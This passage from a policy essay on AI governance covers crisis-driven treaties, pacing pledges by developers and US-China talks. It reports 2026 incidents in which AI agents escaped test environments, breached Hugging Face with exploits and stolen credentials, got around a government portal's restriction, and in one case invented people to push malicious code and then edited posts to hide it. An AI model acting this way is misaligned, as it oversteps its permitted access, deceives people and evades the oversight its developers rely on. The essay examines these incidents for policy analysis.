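A crisis can raise that cost quickly. It also shortens the time for decisions and concentrates authority in a few people who can overrule the usual objections. The 1986 disaster at Chernobyl led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues admit that crises do not reliably produce good rules, and treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

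These precedents support a narrower conclusion than the argument needs. Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis are better precedents for safety standards and incident reports than for a moratorium, because countries went on running reactors and banks went on lending. The cases studied were also ones that drew a large response, so they cannot show how often a crisis draws none.

Leicht is more pessimistic, and suggests that the conditions for a preventive agreement may never arise. One reason is that governments' views of AI can change while they negotiate, as happened with the EU's AI Act. Another is that policymakers are growing used to AI progress, so each wake-up call has less effect than the last. He expects many small agreements, each responding to a particular problem, such as an AI-assisted attack, the spread of superintelligence to rogue actors, mass migration after economic disruption,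 or an arms race that starts to hurt the countries leading it.

Only some of these are disasters. One of Leicht's models is the 2015 agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. It addressed one danger from one country. The United States led the deal and China and Russia supported it, although no Iranian bomb had gone off. The deal did not last. His argument therefore implies that inaction has to become damaging, which is close to ripeness theory, but not that the damage has to come from a catastrophe.

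### The warnings of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested whether smaller shocks would be enough to bring about agreement. The best known began when OpenAI put two models, one of them unreleased, in a test environment without internet access and gave them a cybersecurity problem. According to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), the models tried to cheat, using previously unknown software flaws to cross OpenAI's network and reach a computer with internet access. They worked out that the answers were probably at Hugging Face, a public library of AI models and datasets, and broke in with stolen passwords and further flaws.

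The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the immediate burden fell on Hugging Face, which had to cancel credentials, repair its systems and call in law enforcement. OpenAI paused some work and delayed its next model, Astra.

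An earlier breach, on 18 June, became public later. An OpenAI agent was looking up Australian spending on medicines for an internal test. When a government health portal refused it some of the information, it got around the restriction. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia also had to investigate three other websites. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the government threatened legal consequences. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* adds that Australia was already considering new AI rules.

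In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

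The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But the incident burdened the people the agent tried to deceive and GitHub, which hosts the project and helped to clean up. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and an error in some runs made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood that their targets were real. Still, nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone, and some misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In response, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring its tests live.

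Other developers found similar cases. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* covers four in which its Claude models entered outside systems, the earliest known in January 2026. The company found three in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts but didn't find the fourth until August. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the causes differed. OpenAI's agents escaped, while Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. He said the common factor was that nobody was monitoring them.

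### Did the warnings change policy?

The White House first responded to the Hugging Face breach by monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, members of Congress introduced two bills that could stop a developer's work. The FRONTIER Act would require outside audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system.

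Neither had become law by early December. In September President Donald Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said that Congress could not rush. Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed an accord that month, but it was voluntary. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined the two subjects, so the answer may reflect anger about data centres as much as fear of losing control of AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still predicts that new rules will be hard to pass.

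The United States and China agreed in September to set up their incident channel. Paul Triolo told VOA that a break-in by an AI agent would be a likely reason to use it, but his comment does not show that the breaches led to the agreement.

Political science research on "focusing events" helps explain the limited response. Drawing on work by Thomas Birkland and others, Wilkinson and colleagues describe these as rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm and capture public attention. They can reveal hidden risks and change how leaders see the consequences of inaction, but attention soon moves on and the opportunity to act passes. The 2026 breaches were visible, but there were several and they did little harm. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage among the harms that would let the government step in under the act. None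 of the 2026 incidents is known to have reached either figure.

Research on focusing events has the same weakness as ripeness theory, because it is tempting to call an event "focusing" only after policy has changed. Wilkinson and colleagues try to go further by naming conditions that decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules. Leaders must describe the incident as a shared threat, someone must have accepted authority to act, institutions for cooperation must already exist, and the main parties' incentives must align. At least two of these conditions were doubtful in the American case, since the president rejected the warnings and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for AI expertise, had a budget of about $10 million a year. CNAS puts AISI's budget at about $88 million.

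### When the shock is too large

A bigger disaster might overcome these obstacles, but it might also be irreversible. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident ten times as damaging is a tenth as likely, and that governments act only after an incident at least a tenth as bad as an irreversible catastrophe. The first incident bad enough to make them act would then have a 10% chance of being irreversible. If they acted after an incident only a hundredth as bad as an irreversible catastrophe, the chance would be 1%.

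No one knows how the frequency of AI disasters depends on their size, and the relationship may not be smooth. A system that could permanently escape human control might also be able to hide its failures until it escaped, so no medium-sized disaster would come first as a warning. People who expect this have reason to want an agreement before any disaster, while those who expect accidents to worsen gradually can more reasonably hope to learn from one.

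A disaster could also start a conflict. VOA reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. A victim may not be able to tell an accident from an attack. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from an American company's servers and might assume that the American government had ordered it. They would then have a reason to build stronger AI of their own rather than slow down.

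The Australian case suggests how long such a misunderstanding could last. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it. An incident channel would not have helped during the first 54 days, because neither OpenAI nor the US government had anything to report. Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to suspect an attack.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage describes a faster route to war, in which automated military systems on both sides could react to each other before any human understood what was happening, much as the American stock market crashed within minutes in 2010. He thinks existing hotlines may be too slow to stop this.

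### Nine years of talks at the current pace

If talks wait for a crisis, AI will also keep improving in the meantime. The evaluation group METR measures this improvement with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. The table applies that doubling rate to the lengths of earlier negotiations, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

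| Negotiation | Length | Doublings | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test-ban talks | 12 days | 0.1 | 29 hours |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 12 weeks | 0.8 | 46 hours |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months | 2.5 | About 4 working weeks |
| SALT I | 2.5 years | 8.3 | About 4 working years |
| START | 9 years | 30 | About 14 million working years |

The last figure is absurd as a forecast, because no task of that length exists to test a model on, and the measure would become meaningless long before 30 doublings. The trend could also slow. But even if horizons doubled only once a year, they would grow 512-fold in nine years. If an AI treaty took that long to negotiate, the technology would be very different by the end, and any term that depended on what models could do at the start would be out of date.

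The arithmetic is a weaker guide to danger, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. It also does not prove that negotiation is futile. Governments can write a treaty whose thresholds change without a new round of talks. They can also finish faster if they prepare the substance in advance, as they did for the two shortest talks in the table.

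### Could a faster race be safer?

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race would reduce the danger by shortening the period of uncertainty between rivals. In a security dilemma, a state arms to protect itself, its rival cannot tell defence from preparation for attack, and both end up less safe. AI makes this worse because progress lies in code, data and private computing clusters that outsiders cannot count. Kreps writes that similar uncertainty between the superpowers from 1945 to 1962 contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

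Kreps also expects AGI to help once it arrives. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. Her argument depends on governments being able to observe one another's test results and the scale of their training runs. She places full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so the uncertainty would last a very long time.

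Brundage's companion chapter disputes most of these assumptions, though it does not answer hers directly. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If so, the uncertain period is already short, and hurrying would mainly leave less time for safety work. As evidence that competition makes developers cut corners, he notes that companies once held finished models back for many months but now give outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Faster progress would also give a frightened government less time to check its information before striking first.

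The incidents of 2026 favour Brundage on one important point. Kreps's argument depends on rivals seeing each other's progress, but OpenAI did not know for a week what its own models had done. Kreps could reply that this is the kind of obscurity she warns against. But in her argument, stability comes mostly from transparency, which governments could increase without speeding up AI development.

### Persuasion and preparation

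If waiting for a crisis is too dangerous, supporters of limits have to make governments ready to agree without one, perhaps by persuading leaders that the danger already exists. Warnings from AI companies are not very persuasive, because the companies have so much at stake. When several AI chiefs called for a slowdown in September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

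Evidence that others can examine may be more convincing than a forecast. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study part of the Hugging Face breach, and they published a 91-page analysis. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for American and Chinese officials is to begin comparing how they see the risks. But in RAND's model, believing in the danger is not enough to make restraint the better choice, because the model counts only the extra danger that racing adds.

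Chester Crocker, the American mediator in southern Africa, recommended "positioning", or getting terms, contacts and institutions into place before the parties are ready. Wilkinson and colleagues apply much the same idea to AI. They want governments to draft agreements in separate parts that leaders could adopt quickly, with limits on unacceptable risks already written in. They would give AI safety institutes formal authority in a crisis and define in advance what would activate it. They also propose private channels between governments and between experts, and tested methods for shutting models down.

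The American bills of July 2026 give positioning some support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act came out of a draft its sponsors had released on 4 June, weeks before the breach. Having a text ready let them introduce the bill almost at once, but it did not get the bill through Congress.

A draft can also fail to cover the crisis that occurs. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would apparently not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Separate, narrow drafts for several kinds of crisis reduce this risk and take little work to write. In terms of ripeness, positioning strengthens the belief that there is a way out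 but does not make the race more painful. Its main benefit is that governments might act on a smaller warning.

### Coercion and the threat of sabotage

Coercion is a direct attempt to make racing more painful. Brundage suggests that countries or companies that break safety standards could lose access to advanced chips, face tariffs or embargoes, or, in extreme cases, face military action. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive attack because the target would have broken a rule it knew about. Without an agreed rule, pressure is more likely to produce the resistant reaction that Zartman describes.

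Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*, relies on a threat of this kind without requiring an agreement first. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. They could begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt training runs, and finally attack data centres or their power supplies. Data centres are large and hard to protect, so Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make the standoff more stable by clarifying how they would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

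The idea is attractive because it could create a stalemate without a disaster and because it relies on self-interest rather than trust. If both governments believed that any bid for dominance would fail, each might prefer a limit with inspections to permanent sabotage.

It has serious problems, though. A government has to know when its rival is close enough to justify an attack. Nuclear deterrence responds to a launch, but AI development has no equally clear moment, and the signs are hidden for the reasons Kreps gives. Attacking too early could start a war over a harmless project, and attacking too late would achieve nothing. Brundage notes that the superpowers had years to work out the rules of nuclear deterrence, whereas the situation in AI could change within weeks or months.

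The threat of sabotage could also speed up the race. The Lowy Institute essay on the "suicide region" argues that when the winner takes everything, deterrence gives way to an incentive to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the rival does. A state that expected sabotage would have the same incentive. It would also have a reason to hide and fortify its data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

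Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues raises the problem of attribution. A state can deny a cyberattack or an act of sabotage, so the victim may not know whom to punish. The 2026 breaches make this worse, because an escaped agent that entered a Chinese laboratory's network would look very much like the sabotage Washington had threatened, and Beijing might retaliate for an accident.

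James Fearon's argument that AGI will not overcome nuclear deterrence also undermines the case for sabotage. If he is right, a rival's project is not dangerous enough to justify attacking a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that governments may attempt sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to have known rules for it. That is a good reason to discuss thresholds and keep communication channels open, but a weaker reason to rely on the threat of sabotage instead of an agreement, since a government could justify a penalty more easily if both sides had already agreed what would count as a breach.

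## Can rival developers bind themselves before governments do?

Developers decide what to train, so in principle they could slow down without waiting for a treaty or a disaster. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about why this is hard. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints the text, in which the signatories describe each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

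### What a company loses by slowing alone

A company that holds back gives its rivals time to release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) adds that this loss grows as AI takes over more of the research. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If AI could do all of a competitor's research, thousands of copies could work around the clock, and the same pause might put OpenAI several months behind, at a time when the danger would also be greater.

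The company could also lose influence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible developers could no longer do useful safety research. This fear is reasonable, but a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use it to justify almost any speed.

A government would count these losses differently. If Anthropic paused and its customers moved to OpenAI, Anthropic's shareholders would lose a great deal, but the United States would keep its lead over China. A government also has to count harm to the public, which the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore. A company may therefore see more harm in slowing down alone, and less in racing, than its government does. The positions can reverse when all American developers slow down together, because none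 loses ground to another, but a government that fears China may still object.

### "We stop if the others stop"

A conditional promise can remove much of the loss from slowing alone. Suppose two companies face the payoffs in the first table, where each gets 7 if both hold back, 6.2 if both race and 7.4 if it races alone. If one company promises to stop whatever happens, its rival does better by racing, because it gets 7.4 instead of 7.

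Suppose the first company promises to hold back only for as long as its rival does. If it can see the rival's choice immediately, the rival can no longer race alone. The rival must choose between 7 if both hold back and 6.2 if both race, so it holds back too. If the rival refuses, the first company keeps racing and has lost nothing by making the offer.

The offer is weaker if the rival can pretend to stop. If the first company discovers the deception before the rival gains from it, both race. Let *d* be the chance of that happening. The rival expects 7.4 − 1.2*d* from cheating, which is less than 7 only if *d* is above one third. If racing alone were worth 8.5 instead of 7.4, *d* would have to be above 65%.

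A company's promise to stop only if its rivals do is less likely to take effect as more rivals are included. If five rivals must stop, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five stop is only 59%. Two companies that each promise to stop after the other will wait forever. They need a shared trigger, such as a date or a test result, that obliges both to stop at once.

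A trigger based on what models can do is hard to define. Anthropic (2026), explaining the changes to its policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models appear before such studies finish. A company that judges its own models also has an incentive to find that they have not crossed a threshold. A trigger based on computation is easier to measure, but like any cap on computation, it would become less effective over time.

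Outside checking could address both deception and self-serving judgements. Amodei has proposed that evaluators from groups such as METR work inside each company, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They would have roughly the access of an employee and would report incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this access, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that they have not granted all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between checking and secrecy thus applies to companies as well as armies.

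Companies may also need legal permission to slow development together. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, and a pact to delay better models could look like such an agreement. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow coordinated pacing. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of measures a company can take by itself, such as admitting evaluators, but companies may be unable to bind one another to a joint limit on speed until a government permits it.

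### From Seoul to the dropped pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

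Anthropic had already made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if its models reached a dangerous level of capability before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

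Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold had been reached. Politicians had turned against regulation. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk.

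Anthropic's old pledge was less firm than many people had thought. A footnote would have let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's safety framework has a comparable exception.

The biggest change was to Anthropic's default safeguards. They used to be strict, and Anthropic could weaken them if its rivals did not match them. They are now weaker, and Anthropic will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules work similarly when Anthropic knows what its rivals are doing. When it doesn't know, the old rule required it to wait, but the new one allows it to go ahead.

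The new policy includes two conditional promises to delay development if necessary. One applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, and lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. Both concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, so they would take effect late. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold, so without better ways to check, the promises may never bind it.

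Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a pledge they doubted Anthropic would keep. They still see a loss, because an actual pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously. Anthropic also kept changing the replacement, issuing three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

### Two essays and a six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that slowing down was now urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together with a devotion that would be catastrophic in more capable systems. He estimated that a similar swarm might be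 able to take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then coordinating companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which do not by themselves slow a company down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that endorsements from rival laboratories came within nine hours, though Demis Hassabis said the details still needed work.

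The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November. It set out principles for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic would also delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

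The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an international slowdown, modelled what these steps would achieve. The six-week delay covers pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, while other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group suspects that its model slightly understates the effect.

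The waiting periods look more useful in the same model. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. This assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds even the principle of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and argues that developers need to stop.

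Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters figures cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). One morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to hurt the company. It would be encouraging if small delays cost companies less than they fear, but a delay that costs little is also weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is more informative because it shows how much further Amodei would go if a law bound his rivals too.

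### The White House Accord

Between the two essays, on 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control: each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

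Trump called the AI safety accord "morally binding". A former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments disagrees in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord records what the signatories "believe each company should" do. The negotiator says government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The accord uses "will" only when the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards.

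The criticism is slightly too harsh about the wording, since the signatories also declare that their companies "are committed to" the controls. But the companies face no penalty if they fail to introduce the controls, and their commercial incentives are unchanged. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max. An AI company could similarly accept an auditor and still conceal whatever would make it fall behind its competitors.

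More seriously, the accord does not limit speed, so all six companies could follow it perfectly and race as fast as before. Its outside auditors and regular meetings are its most useful parts for a future limit. The auditors could supply some of the evidence that conditional promises need, and the companies could use the meetings to agree on a shared trigger if the law allowed it.

### Why would companies ask for limits?

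One explanation is that they are frightened. Employees signed the July letter although many would presumably profit from faster growth, and Amodei says he has worked on AI risks since 2016. Companies have also given up some time and money. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking. In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. But it had released the original Astra even though outside testers could not tell whether the model was safe.

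Another explanation is commercial. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. An analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* said investors were paying for the company's "safety credibility". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Limits could also protect the leaders, because large companies can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than small ones. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were already unhappy in August about frontier rules the government was keeping private. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

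Some of Anthropic's proposals fit this explanation poorly. Its scaling policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and wants companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have followed the rules. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite. The six-week delay also came after Anthropic's share sale on 19 November, which raised $81 billion, so it cannot have been meant to win over buyers in that sale.

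Companies may also be trying to get governments to act because they cannot solve the problem themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. Anthropic had hoped its capability thresholds would produce evidence to persuade governments, and it dropped the pause pledge partly because governments had not responded. OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules on 2 June (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In the spring, however, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was lobbying for strong regulation less than its own argument required.

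A company can act out of sincere fear and still profit from the rules it wants. Its private lobbying would help to distinguish the two motives. A company seeking an advantage would support licences and audits in public but lobby against limits on its own largest training runs, while one that wanted governments to act would help to draft enforceable text and accept penalties. The clearest evidence of fear would be sacrifices that brought no publicity, or support for a rule that burdened the leader more than its rivals.

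Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that bound every relevant party. If he would, his objection is mainly about rivals, and a promise to pause if they do could address it. Otherwise, he values continued progress for other reasons, and even perfect verification would not persuade him to stop.

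### Do company promises help states agree?

Developers can help governments reach a treaty by removing opposition at home. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs a year before the Montreal Protocol, and a president who wanted an AI treaty would find it easier to ratify if developers had asked for one. Companies can also test methods that a treaty would need. By embedding outside evaluators, for example, they will learn how much access an outsider needs to detect a breach and which secrets that access exposes.

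Company promises could also delay a treaty by making one seem unnecessary. Trump praised the accord's "tremendous self-policing aspect", and an official who believes that companies are policing themselves has less reason to bind them. The accord allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps" later, but sets no date. Amodei himself thinks nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

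China may see an agreement among American companies as a way to hold it back. Amodei's plan combines pacing with continued export controls on chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to restrain China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". Trump rejected a slowdown out of the opposite concern, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins.

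Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. This pause would be a more convincing signal than a company's six-week delay, because it would give up more and would come from the government that has to sign the agreement. It would also expose the United States to the risk that makes companies reluctant to go first, which is losing ground to rivals. Starting with embedded evaluators would require less sacrifice, but it would reassure Beijing only if Washington let Chinese officials see enough of the findings to judge them.

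## How ready were the United States and China in late 2026?

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. By early December their meetings had produced a dialogue on AI, a planned channel for reporting AI incidents and several spoken promises. None of these restricts what either country may develop, but they are some evidence of how ready each government is to accept binding limits. That evidence is stronger where the two governments' written accounts agree than where only one side has described a private conversation.

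### Three summits

A few days after Trump's May visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The subject next came up in trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported that economic officials from the two countries discussed a communication channel for AI concerns.

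Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control, while Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

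On 10 November, Bessent set out more ambitious aims for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

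Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The next day, at the White House, he said the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

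Trump's two statements don't necessarily conflict, since he could reject rules written by many countries and still accept some that he had negotiated with Xi. He also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

### What the two governments wrote down

After the Washington summit, each government published a list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American list, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs released its list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two lists describe the dialogue and the channel in almost identical sentences, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. The record for everything else is weaker.

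| Subject | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | September texts of both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | September texts of both governments |
| Use of the name "super intelligence" | American text only |
| Keeping AI under human control | Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Speech by Bessent |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Television interview with Bessent |
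| "Joint guardrails" | Press conference by Trump |
| "Moderate" safety regulations | Television interview with Trump |

The dispute over the name is a reason to be cautious about the spoken claims, because the White House described the name as agreed while China treated it as an American preference. According to the American text, both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". China's own text still refers to an "AI Dialogue".

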